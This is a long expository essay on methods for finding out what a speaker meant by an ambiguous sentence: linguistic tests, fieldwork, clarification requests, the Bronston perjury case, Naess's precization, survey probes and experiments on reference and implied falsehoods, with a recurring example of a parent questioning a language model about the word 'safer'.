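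To show that a sentence has a particular reading, a linguist needs a situation that makes that reading true and the other false, and sometimes no such situation exists. "All the children didn't get a fever" can mean that none did or that not all did. If three children in a group of ten had a fever, the "not all" reading is true and the "none" reading is false. But whenever "none" is true, "not all" is true as well, so a speaker's agreement can only establish the weaker reading, "not all". To look for the "none" reading, a linguist has to see whether speakers reject the sentence when three children had a fever, and they might reject it only because "some children had no fever" would be clearer.

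A cooperative listener who is asked whether a sentence is true may look for a reading that makes it true, even one they would not otherwise have thought of. If a model accepts the vaccine sentence for both trials in fresh sessions, it can give the sentence both readings when prompted, but it may still strongly favour one when nobody describes a trial.

### Cancelling an implied meaning

"Some of the children had a fever" suggests that not all of them did. The speaker can add "in fact, all of them did" without contradicting himself, so "not all" was implied rather than part of the sentence's literal meaning. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that speakers can always cancel implied meanings of this kind. They can't cancel the literal content, so "All of the children had a fever; in fact, only some did" is a contradiction.

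By this test, Richard Ofshe's answer about states implied but did not state that no court had refused him, since he could go on to describe a court's ruling without contradicting himself.

Sadock later pointed out a weakness in the test. A speaker can say "They saw her duck, but I don't mean a bird", which removes one reading of an ambiguous sentence without contradiction. Successful cancellation therefore doesn't show whether the speaker has withdrawn an implication or ruled out a reading, or what he wanted his listener to believe beforehand.

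### One word in two senses at once

Another test applies two descriptions to a single word. Liebesman and Magidor explain the reasoning with the sentence "The ball is spherical and took place at noon," which is absurd even though a ball can be spherical and a ball can take place at noon. The sentence forces "ball" to mean a toy and a dance at once, which it can't, so the oddness is evidence that the word has two senses. If the sentence sounded normal, that would be evidence for one sense.

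Many philosophers and linguists think this test fails for polysemy, where a word's senses are closely related. For example, "The book on the shelf is a bestseller" sounds normal, even though the thing on the shelf is a physical copy and the thing that sells well is a text with many copies. If "book" has a separate sense for each, a single use of the word seems to have both senses at once.

Liebesman and Magidor reply that the example counts against the test only if the two descriptions require different senses. On their account they don't, because a text can be on a shelf through a copy that is there, so "book" can mean the text throughout. On another account they discuss, a book is a whole made up of a copy and a text, and both descriptions apply to that whole. They accept that the test would fail if a rival theory, in which the word expresses both senses at once, were correct. The apparent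 counterexample and any confident use of the test therefore both depend on unsettled theory.

This affects the parent because the possible senses of "safer" are closely related. "The new vaccine is safer, as the drop in sore arms and the drop in hospital admissions both show" sounds normal. That could be because "safer" has one general sense covering both kinds of reaction, or because related senses can combine. An odd-sounding sentence wouldn't have settled the question either, since sentences can sound odd for many reasons. "*War and Peace* is well-written, as is my last e-mail" sounds odd, but that doesn't suggest "well-written" has two senses.

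### What fieldworkers ask speakers

All these tests rely on someone's judgement about a sentence. Linguists who study a language they don't speak natively have to get these judgements from other people. In "On the Methodology of Semantic Fieldwork" (2004), Lisa Matthewson recommended describing a context to a speaker, presenting a sentence, and asking whether it is true or acceptable in that context. She also recommended listening to the speaker's translations and explanations, but treating them as clues to the meaning rather than findings.

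As Chalmers also warned, people can use a word well without being able to define it. Matthewson, in *Semantic fieldwork* (2022), describes a newborn, Toby, who has done nothing but cry. One minute after his birth he smiles, and his father says, "He smiled again!" She asks readers only whether the remark sounds odd, and expects most of them, linguists or not, to notice that it does. A linguist can work out from such judgements that "again" requires an earlier event of the same kind. A speaker asked to explain the oddness might say that babies don't smile so early, which is reasonable but has nothing to do with "again".

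A speaker's explanation can still help the linguist. If the speaker says that Toby must have smiled on the way out, she has pictured a different situation from the one described, and the linguist should repeat the description before recording her judgement. A model's definition of "safer" may also suggest a test worth trying, but the parent should check how the model applies the word before accepting the definition, because ChatGPT has given misleading definitions of its own terms.

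Some linguists reject this kind of questioning altogether. Alexandra Aikhenvald argued in 2018 that it produces artificial results and that fieldworkers should rely on stories and natural conversation. Matthewson replies that a collection of texts can't easily show that something is impossible. Suppose a linguist wants to know whether speakers can attach an evidential, a marker of how they know something, to a noun phrase. One example in the texts would show that they can, but if there are none, that may be an accident, and the linguist would have to ask speakers to find out.

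Other critics complain that fieldworkers ask too few people. In 2013, for instance, Edward Gibson and Evelina Fedorenko called for testing many participants who don't know the hypothesis, using many sentences in varying orders. Matthewson agrees that fieldworkers should borrow some experimental practices, but large samples are not always possible. St'át'imcets, a language of British Columbia that she studies, had about 98 fluent speakers in 2018.

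With a language model, the parent could ask for a judgement in a thousand fresh sessions, but they would still lack other speakers and would learn only how one model tends to interpret the sentence. A judgement from a person or a model is also about a sentence in a context that the questioner supplies, so it doesn't show what someone had in mind when they used the sentence last week.

### Clarification requests in recorded conversation

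Conversation provides different evidence, because the person asking needs the answer and the original speaker is there to give it. In *On the Means for Clarification in Dialogue* (2001), Purver, Ginzburg and Healey looked for clarification requests in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts and transcripts. They took 200 turns from each of 59 dialogues, about 150,000 words in all. Requests made up just under 3% of sentences, and just under 4% outside special settings such as classrooms and business meetings. Their percentages imply about 400 requests.

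| Form of the request | Example | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase | "Eh?" | Over 25% |
| Repeated fragment | "Two people?" | Over 25% |
| Question word | "Who?" | Over 10% |
| Question that spells out the problem | "What do you mean?" | Over 10% |
| Repeated sentence | "You phoned him?" | About 5% or less |
| Words leading up to the missing one | "Some?" (answer: "Toast") | About 5% or less |
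| Guess at the end of an unfinished sentence | "Tacos?" | About 5% or less |

Purver and colleagues also classified the requests by purpose. Nearly half checked what the speaker was claiming or asking, as in "Are you saying that you phoned him?" About 35% checked which words the speaker had used, and about 15% asked what an expression meant or whom it referred to. The parent's "What do you mean by 'safer'?" belongs to the last group, while "Do you mean safer than the old vaccine?" is closer to the first.

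The requests were often ambiguous themselves. In one dialogue, George mentions a piece of "spunyarn" and the other person says, "Spunyarn?" George assumes she is checking the word and answers, "Spunyarn, yes." She then asks, "What's spunyarn?", which shows that she had wanted an explanation the first time, and he explains that it is like tarred rope.

To classify an ambiguous request, the researchers looked at how the other speaker interpreted it and whether the requester was satisfied. If the requester said nothing more, they counted the interpretation as correct. This is a sensible rule for a transcript, but people also let a wrong interpretation pass because it doesn't matter or the conversation has moved on. One expert did all the classifying, so the study had no measure of how often a second person would have agreed.

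In 2015, Mark Dingemanse and colleagues examined 48.5 hours of informal conversation in 12 languages from 8 language families, including English, Mandarin and Siwu, a language of Ghana. They found 2,053 cases, an average of one every 1.4 minutes, in which a listener signaled a problem and the speaker fixed it. Conversation analysts call this other-initiated repair.

All 12 languages had the same three kinds of signal. An open request, such as "Huh?", shows only that something went wrong. A restricted request, such as "Who?", identifies the part that needs fixing. A restricted offer, such as "You mean Anna?", gives the listener's interpretation for the speaker to confirm or reject. People tended to use the most specific signal they could, so a listener who had missed only a name would say "Who?" rather than "Huh?" This saves the speaker work, and on average the signal and the repair together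 were no longer than the utterance that caused the trouble.

The parent's open question and her forced choice resemble the first and last of these signals. She has some reason to prefer the forced choice, since people in conversation ask specific questions when they already know where the problem lies. But they do this to keep the conversation moving, not to find out whether the speaker would have chosen that interpretation unprompted. Many repairs also concern something the listener didn't hear. And researchers can't count misunderstandings that nobody noticed, because no one tried to repair them.

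### Ambiguities that people leave alone

Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied whether ambiguity makes people ask questions. They used 100 dialogues from a building task set in a Minecraft-like world. One person, the architect, can see a target structure but can't build it, and tells a second person, the builder, where to put coloured blocks. Experts had already marked expressions with more than one possible referent, and other people had marked the questions, so they could check whether the two occurred together.

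Builders rarely asked about expressions that referred ambiguously to the preceding conversation. The dialogues contained 182 clarification questions and 218 questions asking for confirmation, but only one such expression was even close to the subject of a later clarification question. Builders mostly asked about the task, such as which colour to use or which way a row should run, and they often placed some blocks and then asked, "Like that?"

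Many of the ambiguities were harmless. When an architect said "that's perfect", "that" could refer to the last block, the last row or the whole structure, but the builder could carry on in any case. Others caused trouble later. One architect asked for blocks on each side of "the previous one", and the builder guessed, built the wrong thing and had to correct it.

Madge and colleagues then gave several language models, dating from 2023 to early 2025, the builder's role at the same points. The human builders had asked about none of the sixteen ambiguous expressions that referred to objects or places in the block world. The models each asked relevant questions about zero to five of them, as judged by one person. Llama 3.3, the largest model, asked five, including which end of the red blocks was "the red end". But the comparison favours the models because they were instructed to ask a question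 if anything might be unclear.

Without such an instruction, five models in *It Depends* (Ellinger and Groh, 2025) seldom asked what the user meant. In one test conversation, for example, a helicopter, an owl and a drum came up before the user asked, "Why can it fly?" The models tended to choose either the helicopter or the owl, or to explain both. When the user also requested simple language, about 97% of replies were direct answers of this kind. How readily a model notices an ambiguity therefore seems to depend a good deal on what else the prompt asks for.

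Even in the human dialogues, a follow-up question may not recover an earlier meaning. The architect who said "that's perfect" may never have decided whether she meant the last row or the whole structure, because nothing depended on it. If a researcher had stopped the game to ask, she might have decided only then, like the man with three sisters. So even when a conversation between people succeeds, that doesn't prove that the speaker of an ambiguous phrase had one reading in mind.

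### Bronston v. United States

Players in the building task usually lost a few blocks when nobody asked a clarifying question. At a bankruptcy hearing in 1966, a creditor's lawyer didn't ask a follow-up question, and the resulting perjury case reached the US Supreme Court. The witness was Samuel Bronston, a film producer whose company had failed. The lawyer asked whether he had any accounts in Swiss banks, and Bronston said, "No, sir." The lawyer asked, "Have you ever?" Bronston replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich."

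Both answers were true. But Bronston had also had a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years and had closed it before the hearing. The lawyer did not ask again about personal accounts, and next asked whether Bronston had nominees with Swiss accounts. Prosecutors later charged Bronston with perjury on the theory that his answer about the company falsely implied that he had never had a personal account. A jury convicted him.

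The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 1973. It agreed that in casual conversation a listener might reasonably infer that Bronston had never had a personal account. But the perjury law applied to a witness who states something he does not believe to be true, and did not mention one who only implies it. The Court also did not want juries to guess whether a true but unresponsive answer was meant to mislead. Because a lawyer can notice that an answer doesn't address the question and ask again, the Court placed the burden of getting a direct answer on the questioner.

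The trial judge had compared Bronston to someone who is asked how many times he entered a shop and says five, when the true number is fifty. The Court rejected the comparison because that person has answered the question with a wrong number, even though he did enter the shop five times, whereas Bronston had not answered the question at all. What an answer commits its speaker to depends on the question, but the Court would not let a jury supply an answer that the witness had not given.

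In the Federal Trade Commission's tile example, the burden falls on the advertiser, whom readers cannot cross-examine. The parent can question a model, as the lawyer could question Bronston, but nobody has trained her to notice when an answer doesn't address the question, and the model is not under oath.

Grice's test can show that Bronston only implied his denial, since he could have added "and so did I" without contradicting himself, but it can't show why he mentioned the company. He may have been evading the question, or he may have thought that "you" included his business, which the lawyer had also asked about. A follow-up question, "Have you personally ever had a Swiss account?", would have required a plain yes or no, and a false "no" would have been perjury. Either answer would have committed Bronston on the Geneva account, though the lawyer might still not have known what he intended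 by his earlier answer.

The parent can likewise use her model's judgements about the two imaginary trials to show that the vaccine sentence allows both comparisons. If she then asks, "Is it safer for children than the old vaccine was?", the answer gives her a claim she can check against the evidence, whichever comparison, if any, lay behind the first answer. To find out about that comparison, she needs to ask what was meant. Survey researchers have long asked people such questions about their own answers.

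## Questionnaires and interviews that ask people what they mean

Philosophers in the early twentieth century often wrote about what "the man in the street" means by truth. The Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess found almost nothing in their books to show how they knew. In the 1930s he began asking people himself, and over the next two decades he developed a theory of what one can learn about a speaker's meaning by asking such questions.

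### The 1938 study of truth

Naess's interviewers asked people for an example of something true, for a definition of "something is true", and for the common characteristic of everything that is true. Ulatowski reproduces two of the interviews in *Ordinary Truth in Tarski and Næss*. In one, the interviewer asked a 22-year-old medical student what true things have in common. The student was silent, then said it was not certain that they had anything in common. The interviewer asked whether he used the word by pure chance, and he supposed that his use was probably founded on something. After more prompting, he wondered whether it mattered who told the truth. The interviewer said no, repeated the question, and got no answer.

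The other respondent, a 36-year-old barrister with an interest in philosophy, wrote that truth was an agreement between something he had thought and the results of observation. He then doubted whether anyone could check for this agreement, and added that the longer one thinks about these matters, the more doubtful the results become.

Overall, 94% of respondents accepted that true things have a common characteristic. The student's interview is a reason to be careful with that figure, because he answered that it was not certain and the interviewer carried on as if he hadn't answered.

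Respondents agreed on little else. Ulatowski reports that only 7% accepted "agreement with reality" as an accurate description of truth, and 5% "agreement with fact". Naess gathered more than 1,000 examples from non-philosophers and could not see how to extract a definition from them. In a later interview he said there were about thirteen interesting differences in how people use "true" and "false". In the lecture slides *Empirical Semantics*, Pelletier (2012) says that some respondents expressed each of the major theories of truth philosophers had proposed by then. Pelletier also says that descriptions of truth as a kind of agreement became more common with age and education.

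The wording also affected which theory people seemed to hold. The logician Alfred Tarski required a definition of truth to imply every sentence like "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white." In 1944 he cited a survey in which only 15% of people agreed that "true" meant "agreeing with reality", while 90% agreed that "it is snowing" is true if and only if it is snowing. When Naess showed his respondents the general formula, "'p' is true if p", reactions were mixed, and one complained that it was repetitive and explained nothing. People can apparently accept a principle in an example but object to it as a definition.

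Naess wrote in *Truth Conceived by Not Professional Philosophers* (1938) that his first purpose was to lead people to react with statements like the philosophers' theories, and that he succeeded. This doesn't imply that the barrister had a theory of truth before the interview, and his answer reads as if he was constructing one while he wrote. Naess also analysed the definitions as if they all answered the same question, although he knew they did not. He guessed that he might need 1,500 or 2,500 people to get 300 definitions of exactly the same thing.

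### Precization

After the war Naess and a group of students in Oslo studied politically important words such as "democracy" for UNESCO, and in 1953 he published his general method in *Interpretation and Preciseness*. He starts by defining two expressions as synonymous for a person in a situation if that person could use either in place of the other. One expression is a plausible interpretation of another if they are synonymous for many people in many situations.

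Naess and Gullvåg (1996), in *Vagueness and Ambiguity*, use this to define a precization, a rewording that removes some readings of a sentence and adds none. Let *I*(*s*) be the set of plausible interpretations, or readings, of a sentence *s*. Then *p* is a precization of *q* if

∅ ≠ *I*(*p*) ⊊ *I*(*q*).

The symbol ⊊ means that the second set contains everything in the first and something more. The requirement that *I*(*p*) is not empty comes from the 1953 definition, which Radler quotes in *Arne Naess' Meta-Philosophy*. Without this requirement, a string of nonsense would be a precization of every meaningful sentence, because nonsense has no readings and the empty set is a subset of every set.

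The vaccine sentence had eight readings, from two vaccines, two comparisons and two senses of "safer".

| Sentence | Number of readings | Are they all among the original eight? |
|---|---|---|
| The new vaccine is safer for children | 8 | Yes (the original) |
| The new vaccine is safer for children than the old one | 4 | Yes, so it is a precization |
| The vaccine approved last month causes fewer serious reactions in children than the old one | 1 | Yes, so it is a precization of both sentences above |
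| The new vaccine is safer for toddlers than the old one | 4 | No, so it is not a precization |

The last sentence sounds more exact than the original, but it makes a different claim, because people don't ordinarily use "children" to mean only toddlers. Sometimes neither of two rewordings is more precise than the other. "Safer for children than the old one" specifies what the comparison is with but not what "safer" means, while "causes fewer serious reactions in children" does the reverse. Each has four possible readings, two of which they share.

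Having fewer readings and being about fewer things are different properties of a sentence, but they are easy to confuse. Fox (1992), in *Intellectual Origins of the "Depth" Theme in the Philosophy of Arne Naess*, discusses "all men are equal", which could mean that all humans are equal or that all male humans are. "All humans are equal" rules out the reading about males only, so by the definition it is a precization, even though it is about more people. Fox counts only "all male humans are equal" as a precization, on the ground that "all humans are equal" has the same readings as the original.

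The parent can use the definition to check the model's reply. If the reply has a reading that the original sentence lacked, the model has changed its claim. But a reply can pass this test and still misreport what the speaker meant. Naess and Gullvåg give the example of a politician who wants to save money by reducing therapy for "patients with chronic mental illness", since this group "cannot be cured anyway". "Chronic" can mean incurable, which makes the claim trivial, or long-lasting, which makes it controversial and probably false. The politician calculates his savings from everyone with a long-lasting illness, but when an opponent attacks him, he says he meant only incurable patients.

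Both rewordings are precizations, so the definition of precization can't show that anything is wrong. But only the long-lasting reading supports his claim about savings, so his first statement relied on that reading whatever he says later. The parent can likewise look at what the model used its sentence to support. If the model went on to recommend switching from the old vaccine, the comparison with adults would not have supported that recommendation.

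### Definiteness of intention

In the same book Naess considered speakers who have never thought of the distinction a questioner asks about. His example was a sentence giving a ship's size in tons, which can measure either weight or volume. Fox quotes Naess's conclusion that an honest speaker must sooner or later admit that he intended neither, because he was unaware of the distinction.

Someone who knows the ton only as a unit of weight would presumably say that he meant weight, and he would be right. Naess's conclusion better fits a speaker who copied the number from a list and took it as a rough indication of size.

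Naess used "definiteness of intention" for how finely a speaker distinguishes between possible meanings of an utterance. *A Plea for Pluralism in Philosophy and Physics* (Naess, 1970) explains how to measure it with a chain of rewordings, called precizations, each more precise than the one before. At some point in the chain, the speaker fails to distinguish the next rewording from its alternatives. Naess called any precization beyond that point "transintentional". For example, someone who says that a vaccine is safer for children may have distinguished "safer than the old vaccine" from "safer for children than for adults", but not serious reactions from mild ones. "Fewer serious reactions" would then be a precization of the sentence that goes beyond what the speaker had in mind.

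Low definiteness is often sensible. An expert at Lloyd's Register of Shipping may need 500 words to explain to outsiders what he means by a ship's tonnage, but most people who mention tonnage don't need that much detail. Naess similarly thought it misleading to say that most physicists accept the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, because few of them make the distinctions that separate it from its rivals, and they don't need to for their work. If a pollster asked them to choose an interpretation, many would probably choose one, and the pollster would record a commitment they had never needed to make in their work.

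Showing what a sentence can mean therefore takes different evidence from showing what a speaker meant by it. Radler cites Ingemund Gullvåg, who observed that preciseness concerns how a community uses a sentence, while definiteness, also called depth of intention, concerns one person's thinking. A survey could show that the vaccine sentence has eight readings without showing that any particular speaker chose among them.

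Definiteness is hard to measure because asking someone about a distinction also teaches them the distinction. The philosopher Benson Mates recommended asking a person what he means by a word, then confronting him with counterexamples and borderline cases until he settles on a definition. Pelletier explains that someone who changes his answer along the way may have changed his mind, learned something, or found a better way to express what he had meant all along. Mates admitted that there seemed to be no practical way to find out what someone means by a word without influencing how he uses it.

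Naess encountered the same problem with teenagers aged 14 to 18 who had never studied philosophy. He found that they expressed very different theories in a crude form, and that their opinions became more precise and detailed when they met repeatedly for group discussions. The teenagers may have been uncovering opinions they already had or forming new ones. Naess described his conclusions as only partly tested hypotheses.

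Radler doubts that a speaker's starting point is ever as uncommitted as Naess supposed. A researcher can interpret a vague sentence only by looking at the situation in which someone says it, and that situation already favours some precizations over others. He thinks that making a vague position precise organises a position the person already held but had not formulated, rather than creating one. This is more plausible when the parent's earlier messages had pointed to a reading.

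### A synonymity questionnaire

To find out which readings people give a sentence, Naess showed them a text and asked whether they could replace one expression with another. Such a questionnaire for the vaccine sentence might look like this:

| Item | What the respondent reads | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The parent's conversation, ending with "The new vaccine is safer for children" | Supplies the context |
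| 2 | "Suppose the last sentence had been 'The new vaccine is less dangerous for children.' Would it have made the same claim?" | Checks that the respondent understands the task, since most people should say yes |
| 3 | The same question about "safer for children than the old vaccine" | Tests the first comparison |
| 4 | The same question about "safer for children than for adults" | Tests the second comparison |
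| 5 | "Do the sentences in items 3 and 4 make the same claim as each other?" | Tests whether the respondent distinguishes them |

A respondent who says yes to item 3 and no to items 4 and 5 has interpreted the sentence as a comparison with the old vaccine. One who says yes to all three doesn't distinguish the comparisons, at least for this purpose. A respondent who accepts both replacements but says that they differ is harder to interpret. She may have changed her reading between the items, or she may be willing to accept any replacement that is good enough for the conversation.

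Item 3 mentions the old vaccine, so a respondent who had never thought about that comparison will have it in mind when she reaches item 4. The researcher can give half the respondents item 4 first to measure the effect of order, but this won't show what they would have thought if nobody had mentioned either comparison. The abstract of Naess's *Synonymity questionnaires in use* (2005) acknowledges that social scientists had shown how imperfect wording influences results. In *Elementary analysis*, another chapter of the same collection, he says that an analyst may first have to investigate definiteness of intention, to avoid looking for exact meanings where there are none.

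One precaution is to take the distinctions from people's own writing. To study the phrase "private enterprise", the Oslo researchers went through two years of the city's newspapers, copied out every passage that used it, and recorded what each passage suggested about the phrase's meaning. They turned these suggestions into a questionnaire that took respondents six hours to answer. The readings it offered were at least ones that some newspaper writer seemed to have used.

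*When Arne met J. L.* (Chapman, 2023) explains why Naess could not replace the questionnaire with a study of newspapers. Naess recorded uses of words on index cards, but he found too few relevant examples in a single text to confirm or refute an interesting hypothesis. He also knew of no way to see a word's meaning just by observing its use, and he gave this as a strong reason to keep the questionnaire.

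### Austin's objections

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin agreed with Naess that philosophers should study how people use words, but thought surveying the public was the wrong way to do it. He preferred to imagine cases in detail with a few trained colleagues and try to agree on what they would say about each.

They disagreed about the word "voluntarily". Austin held that we add such adverbs only when something about an action is unusual, so someone who goes to bed and yawns does so neither voluntarily nor involuntarily. Naess's colleague Herman Tennessen tested this by asking 198 adults in Berkeley eighteen questions of the form "Should we ever say…?", including one about "I yawn voluntarily". He asked for reasons as well as a yes or no.

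Many respondents rejected such sentences as too obvious to be worth saying. A yes-or-no question would not have distinguished this objection from the objection that the sentences are false or break a rule of English. Tennessen also described situations in which the sentences would be useful. For example, someone trying to classify a doubtful action might first agree on a clear case by saying, "I go to enjoy a good movie voluntarily."

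Austin discussed the study with Naess in Oslo in the autumn of 1959. The only record is the notes that Naess, his opponent in the discussion, wrote some time afterwards. According to the notes, Austin praised Tennessen's article but said that the respondents had given wrong answers about their own use of words, perhaps because "voluntarily" was too difficult for them. He also warned that success with experiments in one field could lead people to expect, without good reason, that experiments would do better than informal methods in every other field.

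Austin was right that people can misdescribe how they use a word, but trained philosophers may do so too. Mates asked what hope there was of agreement in a larger sample if the Oxford professors could not agree among themselves. Stanley Cavell defended Austin by arguing that native speakers need no evidence for what is said in their language, because they are the source of that evidence. Jerry Fodor and Jerrold Katz replied that Cavell had overlooked the difference between what speakers say and how they describe their own and others' speech.

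When a model's definition of a word such as "safer" conflicts with how it uses the word, Austin would have trusted only an expert to resolve the conflict, while Naess would have wanted to know how often such conflicts occur and in which contexts.

### The random probe

Most survey researchers can't spend six hours on one phrase. They use closed questions, which offer a fixed set of answers, and may never find out how people interpreted the questions. In 1966 the American sociologist Howard Schuman proposed a check that takes little time, the random probe. According to *Methodological Report 51* of the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, interviewers ask random subsamples of respondents to explain or elaborate on their answers to a sample of the closed questions.

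Schuman tried follow-up questions in a survey of about 1,000 men in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. Interviewers asked each man roughly 200 closed questions and followed up on ten of them, chosen at random for each man, with a neutral request such as "Could you tell me a little more about that?" This added ten questions to each interview and produced about fifty explanations per closed question.

A coder then read each explanation without looking at the closed answer and tried to predict that answer. Clear explanations that led to a correct prediction got the highest rating. Less clear ones that still led to a correct prediction came next, and explanations that led to a wrong prediction or none got lower ratings. The average rating for a question showed whether people had understood it roughly as Schuman intended, and the average for a person showed how well that person had coped with the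 interview.

Suppose a survey asks parents whether the new vaccine is safer than the old one. One mother answers yes and explains, "My eldest had a terrible fever after the old one, but the baby was fine." A coder who reads only the explanation would easily predict "yes." A second mother explains, "I don't think they should give so many at once." The coder could not tell which answer she had chosen and would suspect that she had understood the question differently. A third mother answers yes but explains, "The old one at least had years of testing behind it." The coder would wrongly predict "no," which would suggest that the mother had misunderstood the options or chosen carelessly.

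The mismatches are the most informative, because a successful prediction shows only that the explanation fits the answer. The first mother may have chosen "yes" because she thinks new things are usually better, and then remembered the fever when the interviewer asked her to elaborate. Researchers who study language models use a similar test, counterfactual simulatability, which measures whether an observer can use an explanation to predict the model's answers to altered questions.

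### Interviewers who may clarify a question

The random probe checks how people interpreted a question after they have answered it. Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad studied what happens when interviewers clarify the meaning before they record the answer. Survey organisations had long discouraged this because they wanted every respondent to hear exactly the same words, but people may interpret the same words differently.

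In an experiment published in 1997, professional interviewers from the US Census Bureau telephoned 43 people and asked twelve questions from government surveys about housing, work and purchases. The respondents answered from descriptions of fictional situations, so the researchers knew the correct answers under the official definitions. One question was whether a character called Kelley had bought any household furniture. She had bought an end table in the simple version of the story and a floor lamp, which the official definition did not count as furniture, in the complicated version.

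Half the interviewers read the questions as written and left respondents to interpret them. The others could explain the definitions, even if respondents didn't ask.

| | Interviewer reads the question as written | Interviewer may clarify |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, simple situations | 97% | 98% |
| Correct answers, complicated situations | 28% | 87% |
| Typical length of interview | About 3½ minutes | About 11½ minutes |

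The respondents who called a lamp furniture had read Kelley's receipt correctly and given the right answer to a slightly different question, but the recorded "yes" didn't show this. Clarification tripled the length of the interview and made a difference only in complicated cases. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how common those cases are in real life, which the experiment can't show because it used equal numbers of simple and complicated cases.

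In a study published in 2000, Conrad and Schober interviewed a national sample of Americans about their own homes and purchases. Everyone had a standard interview first. In a second interview, some had the standard version again and others had an interviewer who could clarify the questions. People changed 11% of their answers in the repeated standard interview and 22% when the interviewer could clarify. Of the reported purchases that people described, 57% fitted the official definitions after standard interviews, compared with 95% after interviews with clarification.

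People don't always ask for clarification when they need it. In later experiments, respondents were more accurate when interviewers could volunteer a definition than when interviewers had to wait to be asked. Someone who is sure that a lamp is furniture has no reason to ask for a definition, just as a parent who sees only one reading of the vaccine sentence has no reason to question it.

The interviewer in these studies gives respondents a definition they may never have considered. This is fine because the researchers want to know what people bought, which the definition doesn't change, but it would be a poor way to find out what respondents had originally meant by "furniture". Similarly, if the parent tells the model to use "safer" to mean fewer serious reactions and asks again, the new answer will be clearer, but it won't show what "safer" meant in the first one.

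### Who "Gödel" refers to

In 2004 Edouard Machery, Ron Mallon, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich asked people about a story based on one of Saul Kripke's. In the story, John has learned that Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and knows nothing else about him. But a man called Schmidt actually did the work, and Gödel got hold of the manuscript and claimed the credit. They asked whether John, when he uses the name "Gödel", is talking about the man who made the discovery or the man who took the credit.

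If a name refers to whoever fits the description that speakers associate with it, the answer is Schmidt. If it refers through its history of use, as Kripke argued and as in the earlier example of Peano, the answer is the thief. Philosophers had mostly assumed that everyone shared Kripke's judgement. The researchers gave two such stories in English to 31 American students of Western background at Rutgers University and 41 Chinese students at the University of Hong Kong. The Americans chose Kripke's answer about 57% of the time, and the Hong Kong students about 32%.

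The researchers' question, "Who is John talking about?", was ambiguous. It can mean whom John has in mind or whom the name he uses refers to, a distinction Kripke himself had drawn. Kirk Ludwig in 2007 and Max Deutsch in 2009 objected that a student could accept Kripke's theory of names and still answer "Schmidt", because John intends to talk about the man who proved the theorem.

Researchers later reworded the question to remove the ambiguity. In 2011 Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood pointed out that respondents might answer from the point of view of the narrator, who knows about the theft, or of John, who doesn't. Roughly a fifth of American students chose the thief when asked whom John thinks he is talking about, and well over half did when asked whom he is actually talking about. This shift is larger than the original gap between the two universities, so respondents to the single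 forced-choice question had been answering at least two different questions.

The gap between the groups remained, however. In 2015, Machery, Sytsma and Deutsch asked whom John is actually talking about, regardless of whom he might intend, and Americans still chose the thief more often than Chinese respondents did. In a 2018 study, Jincai Li and colleagues had people judge whether a statement containing the name was true in a story, much as linguists do, without asking about reference at all. They found a similar difference between American and Chinese participants, including seven-year-olds.

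Researchers still dispute what the difference means. Genoveva Martí has argued that asking people whom a name refers to elicits their theories about names, when the relevant evidence is how they use names. Machery and colleagues replied with a study in India, France and Mongolia, in which people's judgements about reference largely agreed with their judgements about truth. But judging someone else's sentence still differs from using the name oneself. Li and colleagues suggested that the groups might differ in whose perspective they adopt when following a story. If so, the reworded questions may have been less ambiguous, but people may still have interpreted them differently.

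### Whether the question supplied the distinction

The four designs differ in how easily a question could put a distinction into a respondent's head and then count it as a finding.

| Design | Where the distinction comes from | Could the question have supplied it? |
|---|---|---|
| Synonymity questionnaire | The researcher writes out the alternatives | Yes, as soon as the respondent reads the first one |
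| Random probe | The respondent explains an answer in their own words | The closed question could have, but the probe adds nothing |
| Conversational interview | The interviewer gives an official definition | Yes, deliberately |
| Gödel question | The story describes two men, and the options name both | Yes, for anyone who had no view about how names work |

Supplying a distinction to respondents does the least harm in the conversational interviews, because researchers can check the answer against a purchase. The Gödel experiments have no such check, but they compare two groups who read the same words and answered differently. The wording alone can't explain that difference, so something about the respondents must have differed before they read the question. It may have been how they interpret questions rather than what they mean by names.

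The parent has no correct answer or second group to compare with, but she could compare conversations. If the model answers "than the old vaccine" after she has written about switching vaccines, and "than for adults" after she has written about vaccinating the whole family, the forced choice alone can't explain its answers, because the choice was the same in both conversations.

It would also help her to start with something like a random probe, in a copy of the conversation where she has not yet mentioned either comparison. If the model's explanation mentions the old vaccine there, it can't have taken the idea from her question. The explanation may still be a plausible story that the model composed after answering. A random probe can't detect this in people either, and they sometimes give fluent reasons for a choice they never made.

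## Experiments on accountability and invented reasons in people

Suppose a parent asks a pharmacist about switching from an old vaccine to a new one, and he tells her that the new one is safer for children. She switches, and the new vaccine turns out to cause more reactions than the old one. The pharmacist says he only meant that it was safer for children than for adults. The parent may wonder whether she can fairly hold him to the comparison she relied on, and whether he had that comparison in mind when he spoke. Psychologists have studied accountability by seeing whom people blame and distrust after a false message. To study how well people know their own minds, they have mostly asked people to explain choices they have just made.

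### Stated, presupposed and implied falsehoods

Mazzarella, Reinecke and colleagues (2018), in *Saying, presupposing and implicating*, measured a speaker's commitment by how people treat the speaker after a message proves false. In one story, the participant is a supervisor who finds the projector missing from a conference room and asks the team why. Adam replies that Louis removed it and that it is at the central office. Joe replies, "Louis gave a presentation at the central office yesterday," which implies the same thing. In other versions, Peter writes, "It was Louis who removed the projector," which presupposes, or takes for granted, that somebody removed it. The supervisor later learns that the projector was only out of place and that Louis had used a different one. The participant then chooses which of two colleagues to give a demeaning project and which to ask for advice about kindergartens.

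The researchers recruited 291 people online, and each read one story with two speakers. The researchers dropped 130 people who did not agree that the implying speaker had meant the false message, since they might have trusted him only because they were unsure what he meant. Of the 41 remaining people who compared an implying speaker with one who stated the falsehood, 73% chose the implying speaker for advice. Of the 39 who compared him with one who presupposed it, 77% did. Speakers lost about as much trust by presupposing the falsehood as by stating it. When the researchers repeated the first comparison with 50 people, 70% chose the implying speaker. People showed no reliable preference about which speaker to punish in any of these groups.

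These figures show how many people preferred one speaker, but not how strongly. If everyone had trusted Joe slightly more than Adam, the result would have been 100%. Joe's words were also true, since Louis had given a presentation, so some participants may have been giving him credit for accuracy.

### Promises that someone relies on

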